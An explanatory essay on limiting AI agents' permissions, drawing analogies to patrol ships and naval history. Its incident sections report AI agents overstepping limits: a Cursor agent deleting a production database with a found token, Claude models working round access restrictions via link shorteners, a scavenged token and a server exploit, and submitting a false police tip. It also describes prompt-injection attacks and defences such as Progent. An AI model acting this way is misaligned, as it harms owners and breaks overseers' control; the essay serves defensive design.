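| Kind of limit | On a patrol vessel | On an AI agent | How it fails |
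|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in | No heavy gun, modest speed, small crew | No credential, no network connection, no skill | Someone supplies the missing means, or the system finds them |
| Permission | Rare | A server rejects a request, or a firewall blocks an address | The refusal has a gap, or nobody set it up |
| Instruction | Patrol boundary, rules on using force | System prompt, project rules, trained refusals | The system misunderstands or disobeys, or the wording leaves the act open |

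The built-in limits in the table are weaker for an agent than for a ship. An agent without a credential for a company's payroll system cannot change anyone's salary, even if it has misunderstood its task or an attacker has planted instructions in its email. But this also relies on a permission limit, because the payroll system has to refuse access without a credential. The credential also has to be missing from everywhere the agent can look, including old, forgotten files.

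A computer without a network connection is a better example. An agent running on it cannot send an email or submit a web form, regardless of its instructions. A firewall that blocks most addresses is only a permission limit, and telling the agent that it is offline creates no barrier. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them online.

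The closest equivalent to the missing gun is a missing skill. A model that cannot write working attack code will probably not break into a well-kept server, even with a fast connection and plenty of time. But an inspector can see that a ship has no 76 mm gun, and can't be as sure that a model lacks a skill, because a model that fails a test might pass it with a better prompt. Even an agent that runs on a small or narrowly trained model may also be able to make up for a missing skill by downloading a program or calling a stronger model. An owner who relies on a missing skill therefore has to consider the agent's tools as well.

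### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026 an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. As part of an automated test, it had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was about the homicide and had a form where the public could submit information.

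Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the instructions, which barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying things and sending anything "destructive", but did not rule out submitting forms. Claude wrote that it might have information and claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of a perpetrator. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

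An instruction limit failed here because of a gap in its wording. Claude arguably obeyed every rule on the list. It gave no name, bought nothing and did not log in to anything, and it is debatable whether a false tip counts as "destructive". According to Anthropic, Claude seems to have been producing example content for the task, not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal. If so, this was an honest mistake, which is the easiest of the three forms of misbehaviour to guard against.

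The 1924 liquor treaty was better drafted than Anthropic's instructions in one respect. It listed what officers could do and so ruled out everything else, whereas the instructions listed only what Claude could not do. That left a great deal open on the public web, and someone writing such a list is unlikely to think of a police tip form. An instruction to read pages and submit nothing would have been clearer. But it would still have depended on Claude following it, and a clear list did not keep the crews chasing the *I'm Alone* within its limits.

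No permission limit on Anthropic's side stopped the submission. Taking away Claude's credentials would not have helped, because a public tip form doesn't require any. The receiving website kept the tip from going further. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. Anthropic had no control over how the site sorted its tips.

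Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, more than ten weeks later, according to reporting that Bot Mutiny cites. The police learned of it in October and called the delay "unacceptable". They saw no sign that anyone had breached their systems, which is unsurprising because Claude had used the form as any visitor could.

Anthropic's response included all three kinds of limit. It said it was changing its training to make further misbehaviour less likely, which strengthens an instruction limit, but acknowledged that alignment training alone is not yet enough. It also built tools that, in testing, blocked all the cases it had described. These add a permission limit, although blocking known cases is weak evidence that they would block new ones. Finally, it turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked reliably. This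 comes closest to a built-in limit and is the only one of these measures that would stop a form submission nobody had thought to forbid.

The same disclosure included failures of permission limits. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude used link-shortening services to get round limits in the tool it used to fetch web pages. Bot Mutiny describes another case, in which Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, could not reach a university's scientific tool that it needed, so it found and exploited a flaw in a script on the university's server to run commands there.

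Anthropic attributes most of this behaviour to "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. These cases make the second premise harder to defend. An agent that is only trying to finish its work may look for gaps in a permission limit, as an attacker or a hostile agent would, and a capable agent may find them.

### The PocketOS deletion

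PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live copy that customers depended on. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Mason Leib (2026) reported for ABC News in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that the deletion took about nine seconds.

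The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives the sequence of events:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate setup for trying out changes before they go live.
2. It found that a credential did not match and tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.
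3. It needed a token to do so and found one in a file unrelated to the task.
4. It sent Railway's servers a single request to delete the volume, and they carried it out without asking for confirmation.

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. But Railway did not restrict tokens by purpose, so this one gave authority over everything PocketOS kept there. The volume turned out to hold the production database. Railway stored the volume's backups inside the volume, so the same request deleted those too. The latest copy Crane could recover was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from companies that no longer had a record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

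Crane wrote this account angrily, while the data still appeared to be lost, and had good reason to blame the suppliers. But Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, confirmed the main technical points to ABC News. He said the agent had a token with full permissions and had used an old route into Railway's systems that lacked the company's usual delay before deletion.

An instruction limit failed first. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed rules it had broken, including one against running destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, since a language model can write a plausible explanation without any record of the cause. As the agent quoted it, the rule covered only destructive commands in git, a program for tracking changes to code. Deleting a Railway volume is not a git command, so the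 wording had a gap, as it did in Philadelphia, though a sensible programmer would have understood that the rule's purpose covered the deletion too.

The permission limit Crane was counting on did not exist. Crane thought the token was for web domains, but Railway's servers accepted it for everything. The servers worked as designed when they checked the token, found it valid and deleted the volume. An owner who knows what a credential is for, but not what it can do, can easily think it is more limited than it is.

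The agent also appeared to have a built-in limit, since nobody had given it a credential for production, but it could read a file containing a token that allowed deletions there. Like the methyl isocyanate at Bhopal, the token was a hazard stored for convenience. Crane writes that PocketOS would never have stored the token had anyone known what it could do.

According to VPN Central's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds*, Railway's official connector for AI agents already left out destructive actions by design. An agent that could act only through this connector could not have deleted a volume. But the PocketOS agent could also send requests directly, so the connector's limit did not stop it. A built-in limit has to apply to everything the agent can use, just as removing a ship's main gun does little if the crew has another one below deck.

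One limit did hold, as a customer's token apparently couldn't reach the separate disaster backups that Railway kept at another site. Cooper said that staff restored the data within 30 minutes of making contact with Crane, who had announced the recovery by Sunday. Railway then delayed deletions made through the old route as well, which Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* describes as an extension of Railway's 48-hour policy. In Kletz's terms, Railway had put a dangerous operation into a less dangerous form, because an agent can still ask to delete a volume by mistake but someone has two days to notice.

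### When an owner can remove the hazard

In both incidents the owner could probably have removed the hazard and still done the work. The task in PocketOS's staging environment did not need a token with power over production, and PocketOS could have kept that token somewhere the agent could not read. For at least some tests, Claude could have practised on saved copies of web pages. Anthropic has since moved some public evaluations offline.

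Kletz's explanation of why the chemical industry was slow to adopt safer designs may apply here. One such design, Higee, was a compact rotating machine for separating liquids and gases. It could halve the cost of distillation equipment, but few companies installed it. Operating managers doubted that rotating machines were reliable, and the saving was too small relative to the whole project to justify the risk of delay. Removing a spare token saves even less on any given day, and it may break something that still depends on the token.

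Some hazards cannot be removed because they are part of the job. Petrol is useful because it burns easily, which also makes it dangerous. Similarly, an agent that posts comments on GitLab needs a connection to GitLab and a credential that lets it write there. The owner can reduce the hazard by issuing a credential that works only for issue 745, but this relies on GitLab's servers to reject every other request, so it is again a permission limit.

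## Fitting an AI agent's permissions to its task

A credential that works only for GitLab issue 745 limits an agent well, but someone has to work out that the agent needs only that issue, and then do the same for the next task. Such a credential follows the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder stated for every program and every user in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They meant it mainly to limit the damage from accidents and errors, and gave the military's "need-to-know" rule as an example.

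Organisations have rarely applied the principle to people task by task, because changing an employee's access for every task takes too much staff time. Most employers instead grant access by role, so everyone in the finance department gets whatever finance might need. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, argues that agents remove this obstacle because their tasks arrive as text, which a program can read to set permissions in milliseconds.

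A navy has even less flexibility than an employer, because it can't take the gun off a patrol vessel for a morning of net inspections and put it back for an anti-smuggling patrol that afternoon. If permissions for each task work as hoped, an owner could match what an agent can do to its job far more closely than a navy can match a ship's equipment to its patrol.

### Five places to set a limit

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) applies least privilege at five levels: the tools an agent has, each call it makes, the arguments of the call (the details the agent fills in, such as an address), the data that comes back, and the authority the agent passes to other agents.

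An agent asked to summarise a message doesn't need tools that send, forward or delete mail, as Iyer and Babu (2026) point out in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*. If it has those tools while it reads a message from an attacker, the user is relying on the model to ignore whatever the attacker wrote. Iyer and Babu would leave the tools off the agent's list and have the surrounding software reject calls to any tool that isn't on it.

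If the user then asks for a reply, the agent needs the sending tool, but Iyer and Babu's software adds it only once the user or a trusted check has confirmed the recipient. The protection depends on where that confirmation comes from, and it collapsed in their tests when text planted by an attacker could mark the recipient as confirmed.

An agent with the sending tool can still send the message to the wrong person. A limit on arguments could allow the tool only when the recipient is Alice. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that their method does not prevent an agent from misusing a tool it legitimately has or from filling in bad arguments.

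The fourth level concerns the information the agent receives. A mail-reading tool could return only the message the user asked about, instead of the last hundred. The agent cannot disclose messages it never received, and each extra message gives an attacker another place to hide an instruction.

Finally, the agent can get round its own limits by handing part of the job to a second agent with wider permissions. Security engineers call the second agent a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated such attacks between agents in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a remedy for coding agents, in which software limits the authority available for the whole task before any agent has seen the project's files. Text in those files then cannot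 widen the limit, and helper agents can only receive authority within it.

An owner who uses off-the-shelf software may get only the first level. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports an audit of common agent frameworks, the code packages developers use to build agents. By default, these frameworks controlled which tools an agent had but did not check whether each call was authorised. Similarly, the navy chooses a patrol vessel's gun, but no mechanism checks each shot.

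### Two tools or forty

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, show how far an agent's access can exceed what its task needs. In their example, a user asks a coding assistant to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository, which holds the code and records for one project. The assistant needs two read-only tools for this.

But if the user has connected the assistant with an older type of access token that covers whole repositories, the assistant can use about 40 tools in every repository the user can reach, and 16 of those tools can make changes. For a user with 50 repositories, that could mean around 2,000 combinations of tool and repository when the task requires two.

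In May 2025 Invariant Labs, a security company, reported how an attacker could exploit this. An instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. GitHub also offers finer-grained tokens, and one limited to reading the public repository would have prevented the attack.

But the user's next task may be to fix a failing build (the automated process that turns code into a working program). This requires permission to write code, and the task after that may involve a different repository. The user can create a new token for each task, or create one broad token and stop thinking about permissions. Many people evidently choose the broad token or something like it. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, of which 99.8% had more privileges than they needed.

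### The Rule of Two

The attack on GitHub users required an agent that read text written by an outsider, could see private code, and could publish. In October 2025 Meta proposed the Agents Rule of Two, which forbids an agent from combining untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to act on outside systems, all in a single session.

It is acceptable for an agent to have any two of these three permissions: reading text from strangers, accessing secret information, and publishing or changing things. An agent may read strangers' comments and private code if it cannot publish or change anything. It may work on private code and publish the results if strangers cannot give it text to read. It may also read strangers' comments and reply to them in public if it cannot access anything secret.

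This rule is attractive because nobody has to judge whether a particular message is malicious or would mislead the model. The owner only has to label each tool and data source correctly, but this takes care, because one tool wrongly labelled as having no outside channel would allow the forbidden combination. Microsoft warns about a related mistake, in which an owner reviews an agent's connections to email, files, support tickets and code one at a time and finds each low-risk, but overlooks what the agent could do with all four.

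When an agent loses permission to read a private repository, the code it has already read remains in its working text. Parkinson and colleagues therefore count everything the agent has had access to since the session began, and the count resets only when the software discards that text.

The Rule of Two mainly protects against outsiders who plant instructions. An agent with sensitive data and an outside channel but no untrusted input satisfies the rule but could still delete a database by mistake or leak it in pursuit of its own aim. The rule also forbids some ordinary jobs. An assistant that reads its user's inbox has untrusted input and sensitive data, so it is not allowed to send email in the same session. An agent that has read strangers' comments could not move private code into a public repository without an exception from the owner, or a trusted way to clean the material and hand it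 to a separate session.

### Checking every call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025) built and tested Progent, a more flexible system that checks every tool call an agent makes against rules about tool names and arguments. It blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more, so nobody has to write them by hand.

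In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email with the subject "TODOs for the week".

1. The first rules let the agent search for that email and do nothing else.
2. The email turns out to ask for a summary of the user's recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The rule-writing model proposes to allow three more tools. Because this widens the agent's permissions, it takes effect only after approval.
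3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The model proposes to allow Slack messages to that name only, and because this narrows the permissions, Progent applies the change automatically.
4. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. If this fools the rule-writing model, it may propose to allow the sending of email. That is another widening, so it needs approval, and if the approver refuses, Progent blocks the call.

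A solver, a program that settles logical questions, checks whether each change widens the agent's permissions, meaning that the new rules would allow a call the old ones did not. An attacker may therefore be able to fool both language models without gaining any permissions.

Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for agents under attack, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB, another set. The agents remained about as useful as before, and only 6% of rule changes on AgentDojo needed approval.

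These results support the second premise, that a mandate's limits can hold even when the system misbehaves. The tests measured attacks by outsiders, but Progent blocks a forbidden call regardless of why the agent made it, so it should also work against honest mistakes and against an agent with its own aims. It can't stop an agent from misusing a call that the rules allow, for instance by posting a misleading summary to the right Slack account.

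Approving requests is also harder than the 6% figure suggests. In the example, the legitimate request for more tools and the attacker's request both came from the text of an email. The solver can detect that both would widen the agent's permissions, but not which one the user would want. Having a person decide adds another problem, because users approve most of the requests they see.

### Permissions that expire

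Parkinson and colleagues propose a scheme called elastic least privilege, in which an agent can temporarily get more authority when it needs it, at a price. The agent normally has a small baseline of permissions. Its owner sets an envelope, the most authority the agent can receive without a change of policy. The organisation's security staff set a ceiling that rules out certain actions and combinations altogether, including the combination that the Rule of Two forbids.

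Any permission above the baseline is a temporary lease. In the paper's illustration, a lease lasts up to 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. When the lease expires, the software that issues credentials withdraws the permission, whether or not the agent cooperates.

The agent pays for its leases by the minute from a budget that refills over time. The authors suggest a weight of 1 for reading, 3 for writing, and 9 for changing settings or other people's access. The software adds up the weights and multiplies the total by

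1 / (1 − φ),

where φ is the fraction of the Rule of Two's three ingredients that the session already contains. With one ingredient the multiplier is 1.5, and with two it is 3. With all three it would be infinite, which is another way of saying that the agent can't buy the third. Repeated requests also raise the price, so an agent that keeps asking soon runs short.

For example, an agent that has read public comments, which are untrusted input, needs to fix a failing build in a public repository. The rate for reading the code is 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Writing to a public repository adds an outside channel, so the rate for reading and writing together is (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute, or 14 with the surcharge for a second request. If the agent reads for six minutes and then reads and writes for six minutes, it uses 93 units, compared with 240 if it takes both permissions for 20 minutes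 from the start.

In a second example, a planted instruction leads the agent to collect private repositories, one a minute. Each new repository uses more of the agent's allowance than the last, and after eight the agent has too little left for a ninth. The owner then receives a single request covering 22 more private repositories, although the task was to summarize public issues. The agent also tries twice to publish what it has read. The ceiling blocks both attempts, even though the second comes after the agent has lost its access to the private code.

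Nobody has tested the scheme in practice. Both examples come from a short simulation whose numbers were chosen to make the idea visible, and the paper warns against treating it as an empirical result. Even in the simulation, the ceiling, not the budget, prevented the leak. The budget still let the agent hold eight private repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each, and an agent can disclose a secret in seconds.

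The guarantees also hold only if every credential the agent can use comes from the issuing software, so a stray token like the one at PocketOS would bypass the scheme.

### An experiment with 600 tasks

Noyan's experiment gives an idea of how much task-based permissions might achieve and what their drawbacks might be. A language model generated 600 written tasks for TechCorp, an invented company with six departments. Each task had a label listing the fewest permissions it needed, out of 15. An independent expert who relabelled tasks agreed almost completely with the original labels.

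Noyan scored each permission from 1 to 3 by risk, so an agent with all 15 had an exposure of 31 points. The experiment compared two ways to reduce this exposure. Role-based limits gave an agent every permission its department might need. Task-based limits used a classifier, a small language model that read the task and predicted which permissions it required. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 of the tasks, which took about 14 minutes on one graphics processor, and tested it on the other 100.

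| Limits | Exposure removed | Test tasks denied a permission they needed |
|---|---|---|
| None (all 15 permissions) | 0% | 0% |
| Role | 27.9% | 2% |
| Task | 84.2% | 21% |
| Role and task | 84.4% | 23% |

The task-based limits accounted for nearly all of the reduction in exposure. Adding role limits to them removed only another 0.2 percentage points, and that came from two tasks that lost a permission they needed. The comparison with all 15 permissions slightly overstates the benefit, because a careful company would already limit its agents by role. But Noyan calculates that adding task limits removed 78.3% of the exposure that remained under role limits.

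The exposure score rewards removing any permission, including one that the task needs, so a system that denied everything would score 100%. The last column of the table therefore matters as much as the middle one. It shows that more than a fifth of ordinary tasks would have failed or required someone to grant an extra permission. An owner interrupted that often may well give up and issue a broad credential.

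Before running the experiment, Noyan set a standard for using the system in a real company. It had to deny needed permissions on fewer than 10% of tasks, and its precision, roughly the share of granted permissions that tasks needed, had to be at least 0.90. None of the settings met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, did better on the first condition, denying needed permissions on 11% of tasks, but it granted unnecessary ones on 42%, compared with 23% for the small classifier.

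Noyan also wrote three rules against risky combinations, such as reading a database and making web requests. The rules made no difference when the classifier was working, because it never granted a forbidden pair. Without the classifier, the rules reduced the exposure of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but they blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 would never have used both permissions in the forbidden pair. The Rule of Two could cause similar trouble if an owner applied it to a broad set of permissions, most of which the agent would never use.

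The figures may not carry over to a real company, which would have many more than 15 permissions and employees who write vaguer requests. Noyan tested the classifier on only 100 tasks, all from the same six invented departments it was trained on. Every task was also legitimate. Someone who could alter a task's description might cause the classifier to grant too much, and Noyan lists tests against such attacks as future work.

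### Agents that choose the more powerful tool

After an owner sets an agent's permissions, the agent still has to choose among the tools it may use. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) studied this choice in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offered six tools, three with modest privileges and three with more, and any of the six could complete the task alone.

In one scenario, a user asks the agent to record that an employee has a new manager. The agent can make the change through the personnel system, which checks it, notifies people and keeps a record, or it can write directly to the employee database, which skips those steps. To make the test harder, the first call to each modest tool returned a temporary error, such as a server being down for maintenance. The researchers counted the agent as over-privileged if it used a powerful tool before trying all the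 modest ones.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, but below 10% for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Errors made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but in 13 after trying one modest tool and in 35 after trying two. This looks a lot like the persistence Anthropic described in its own models.

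Ordinary safety training did not reliably stop models from choosing tools with more privileges than the task required. Yang and colleagues trained two small models to refuse harmful requests, and both then complied with such requests much less often. But over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% of scenarios in one model, and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. Telling a model to follow least privilege helped somewhat, but the effect weakened as errors accumulated. Training a model specifically to prefer tools with fewer privileges worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged choices to 27.0%.

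Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tried a simpler remedy on the same scenarios, labelling each tool with its type of privilege and a cost from 1 to 10. For Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger model, this halved the rate of over-privileged choices, from 38.4% to 19.1%. Labels showing each tool's typical response time did not reduce the rate in any of the eight models, so the reduction came from the information about privilege.

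With most models, though, the labels mainly delayed the use of powerful tools. An agent would try each modest tool once, get three errors and then turn to a powerful one, although a second attempt with any modest tool would have worked. Combining the labels with an instruction to follow least privilege worked better. Qwen3.5-397B then completed 51.1% of scenarios without using a powerful tool, up from 18.8%.

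Claude Sonnet 4.6 hardly ever chose a powerful tool too early, with or without labels. But without labels it completed only 19.9% of scenarios, because it usually tried each modest tool once and then stopped to report the errors. The benchmark counts this as a failure to complete the task, but an owner worried about damage might be happy with it.

Labels, instructions and training are all instruction limits, and with each of them some models still chose powerful tools in a large share of cases. In every scenario, the owner could have removed those tools and the agent could still have done the task. The two studies are therefore good reason to remove such tools wherever possible instead of trusting the agent not to use them.

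### Tasks that nobody can list in advance

Least privilege for agents now has wide official support. After an international scientific meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries recommended that developers tie an agent's permissions to its current task instead of its lasting identity. Permissions should change with the task, and an agent should need fresh authorisation for anything outside them. The contributors considered this one of the clearest areas of agreement on managing the risks of agents, although it is not yet a legal requirement.

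The main objection is that this advice assumes someone knows what the task requires. Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation as any action outside the minimal set needed for the user's request, but they admit that this set is "often not known in advance". An agent fixing a failing build can't know which files it must change until it has found the fault. In the Progent example, nobody could tell from the user's request that the agent would need Slack. A request like "sort out my inbox" might require almost any action.

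A task may have no single smallest set of permissions, a problem that *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines. Suppose an agent has to find out when a colleague is free. It could read the colleague's calendar or search the user's email for the colleague's travel plans. Neither permission includes the other, and which one counts as smaller depends on whose privacy the user cares about more.

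MiniScope, another system for limiting agents' permissions, chooses between such options by assigning each a numerical penalty and finding the combination with the lowest total. Someone still has to set the penalties. This difficulty doesn't arise in the 544 scenarios because Yang and colleagues' reviewers discarded any case in which it was unclear which tools had more privilege, but agents in real use will encounter such cases.

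Owners can respond by granting few permissions at first and adding more as needed. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends this, and Progent shows that software can enforce it. This approach weakens the objection but does not remove it, because someone or something still has to decide on each addition, often with little more information than the agent has. Progent needed few approvals and Noyan's classifier made mistakes on about a fifth of tasks, but both handled fairly well-defined requests. Open-ended work would probably require more decisions and produce more mistakes.

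Sometimes the owner can change the task instead of the permissions. Microsoft advises organisations to design an agent's roles around the smallest meaningful units of work, such as creating a draft ticket, and to separate reading from writing. "Sort out my inbox" is too vague to show which permissions an agent needs, but an agent that drafts replies to starred messages only needs to read those messages and save drafts. The user can send the replies.

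## When a small platform has large effects

An agent that only drafts replies to starred messages has very little reach. According to the third premise of the argument for small platforms, the agent's owner can therefore expect little damage of any kind, including damage from other people's reactions. Small ships are a good test of this premise because some have done almost no harm and others have helped to set allies against each other.

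### The loss of the *Naiguatá*

Shortly after midnight on 30 March 2020, the crew of the Venezuelan patrol ship *Naiguatá* radioed a cruise ship that was drifting near the island of La Tortuga. The RCGS *Resolute* was on its way from Buenos Aires to Curaçao with 32 crew and no passengers, and had stopped for engine maintenance. The Venezuelans said the cruise ship was in their territorial waters and ordered it to follow them to port. Its operator, Columbia Cruise Services, said it was more than 13 nautical miles from the island, which would be about a mile outside the territorial sea.

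The fullest account is the *Relatório de Investigação Técnica* (2020) by GAMA, Portugal's marine accident investigation agency. GAMA investigated because the cruise ship, the *Resolute*, flew the Portuguese flag. The Venezuelans threatened to use their weapons if the *Resolute* did not follow. Its captain telephoned the company for advice, and the crew started one engine to resume the voyage. The crew of the patrol ship, the *Naiguatá*, fired shots and came up on the *Resolute*'s starboard side, and at 01:05 the two ships' bows collided. The *Naiguatá* flooded and sank. The *Resolute*, whose hull is reinforced for icy waters, had only minor damage, according to BBC News' *Venezuela navy vessel sinks after 'ramming cruise ship'*.

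Columbia said the Venezuelans had rammed the *Resolute* on purpose and kept pushing, apparently to turn it towards Venezuelan waters. Venezuela's defence minister said the *Resolute* had rammed the *Naiguatá*, and then-president Nicolás Maduro called it an act of "aggression and piracy".

GAMA's reconstruction allows for a third possibility, that the *Resolute*'s steering and suction between the two hulls brought the ships together. The *Resolute* tended to swing to starboard with only one engine running, which would have narrowed the gap. As the faster patrol ship drew past, suction could have pulled its bow across into the cruise ship. The patrol ship then heeled over, and the bulb at the front of the *Resolute*'s hull may have holed it below the waterline. GAMA classed the event as "non-accidental", but only because it arose from a deliberate Venezuelan operation. The investigators obtained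 no evidence from Venezuela, so their account relies on the *Resolute*'s electronic records and its crew's statements.

On any of these accounts, the patrol ship did little harm to the ship it confronted. According to The Maritime Executive's *Venezuelan Navy Patrol Ship Sinks After Collision With Cruise Ship*, the *Naiguatá* was 80 metres long and displaced 1,500 tonnes. It could not withstand a collision with a hull built to push through ice. The political reaction was also modest. Venezuela suggested that the *Resolute* might have been carrying mercenaries, but Baird Maritime's *Venezuelan patrol boat sinks following collision with Portuguese cruise ship* reports that the two countries opened diplomatic channels to ease tensions. It also reports that all 44 Venezuelan sailors survived.

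The case supports the premise, though the outcome involved some luck. An ordinary cruise ship full of passengers might have fared much worse. The other side suffered little damage, but the owner of the limited platform lost a whole ship.

### E-boats and their torpedoes

E-boats, the German motor boats of the Second World War, were much smaller than the *Naiguatá*. They were about 35 metres long, and the main wartime type had a crew of 21 to 24, but each boat carried four torpedoes.

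On the night of 27 April 1944, nine German E-boats left Cherbourg to look for targets in the English Channel. They found eight American tank landing ships rehearsing for the Normandy invasion. The convoy had only one escort because a collision had damaged the other. The landing ships missed British warnings because their radios were on the wrong frequency. The E-boats torpedoed three landing ships and sank two, one in six minutes.

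A monument in Weymouth puts the dead at 749. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Exercise Tiger Debacle, 28 April 1944* explains that this figure may cover the army and navy together or the army alone, in which case the total would be 947. Even on the lower figure, the attack killed more men than the Utah Beach landing they were practising for, according to the Command's *Exercise Tiger*.

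Brett Willis, an Australian naval officer, writes that E-boats accounted for 13 destroyers, 13 minesweepers and 360,000 tonnes of merchant shipping over the whole war. About two-fifths of the merchant tonnage struck mines the E-boats had laid. No more than about three dozen E-boats operated against the Allies' coastal convoys at any time.

Willis contrasts them with American PT boats, which were also fast torpedo boats but were much smaller, with a different type of hull and petrol engines instead of diesels. The PT boats' early torpedoes were faulty, and once the Japanese realised this, the boats were much less of a threat to warships. Their crews mostly used guns against convoys and barges. The two forces also had different boats and fought different enemies in different seas, so the torpedoes probably explain much of the difference but may not explain all of it.

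All of these losses were direct damage, so they don't refute the premise as worded. But they do show that an owner cannot judge what a platform can do by its size or price, since a boat with four torpedoes can do a great deal of damage. An agent with a short list of tools and one powerful credential, like the token that the PocketOS agent found, is closer to an E-boat than to a fisheries patrol ship.

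### Cutting nets off Iceland

Iceland's coast guard used equipment much weaker than a torpedo, but it provoked a reaction far larger than the damage it did. On 1 September 1972 Iceland extended its fishing limit from 12 to 50 nautical miles. British trawlers kept fishing inside the new limit, and four days later a coast guard crew used a new device, the trawl-wire cutter, for the first time.

The crew towed the cutter behind their ship and crossed astern of the trawler, where one of the cutter's four prongs caught and cut a cable that held the net. The trawler then had little choice but to go home. Atlas Obscura's *How Iceland Beat the British in the Four Cod Wars* quotes Mark Kurlansky, who values a lost net at $5,000, plus any fish in it. The Icelandic travel site nat.is reports 82 nets lost in this dispute. If both figures are roughly right, the cutters destroyed about $410,000 worth of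 nets in a year.

Britain first hired three tugs to protect its trawlers and used patrol aircraft to warn the trawlers where the Icelandic coast guard was. In May 1973 the trawler captains threatened to leave, and the government sent in the Royal Navy. *The Cod and the Cold War* (Guðmundsson, 2006) describes the months that followed. British frigates and Icelandic patrol ships collided repeatedly, and an Icelandic sailor died in an accident while repairing collision damage. Iceland closed its harbours to British ships except in emergencies and threatened to break off diplomatic relations. Many Icelanders wanted their country to leave NATO, to which Britain also belonged, and to close the American base at Keflavík.

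NATO's secretary general persuaded Britain to withdraw its frigates, and in October the two governments agreed to let British trawlers catch 130,000 tons of cod a year for two years. But in 1975 Iceland extended its claim to 200 miles, and the cutters and frigates returned. Britain deployed 22 frigates in all against 16 Icelandic vessels, according to Macau Daily Times' *1976 Iceland and Britain clash at sea*. This time Iceland did break off relations, which no other NATO member did with an ally during the Cold War. The dispute ended in June 1976, largely on Iceland's terms.

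The coast guard crews were doing what their government wanted when they cut the nets, and it got the fishing limits it was after. But the nets were worth $410,000, too little to explain a naval confrontation between allies. Britain was defending its trawlermen's access to the fishing grounds. In the 1950s it had also worried about setting a precedent, and Johannesson (2003) quotes a Foreign Office official who feared that the "infection" would spread to the Faroes and Greenland. Public opinion added to the pressure, and the political scientists Vasquez and Owsiak find that domestic politics in both countries encouraged escalation in the 1970s.

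Icelandic crews also used the cutters on West German trawlers. In *Continue Trawling and Continue Negotiations*, Heidbrink (2003) counts at least 35 German nets cut. Germany reacted quite differently, sending fishery protection ships that belonged to its agriculture ministry, not its navy. By January 1974 it had seven of them off Iceland. It called them hospital ships, although their crews also tried to protect the trawlers from the cutters. Heidbrink argues that using civilian ships prevented an escalation at sea, because Iceland would have lost sympathy if it had acted against them.

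Germany retaliated through trade instead. After Iceland's coast guard seized a German trawler, the *Arcturus*, in November 1974, the German authorities banned Icelandic trawlers from landing fish in German ports. The ban seriously damaged Iceland's fishing industry.

The comparison is imperfect, because the coast guard cut fewer German nets and Germany had good reason to stay quiet. Its trawlers were catching about 95,000 tonnes a year off Iceland, and the deal on offer would have reduced this to 65,000. Still, nobody could have predicted from the cutter's design that one country would send frigates and the other would close its ports.

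### HMS Trent's visit to Guyana

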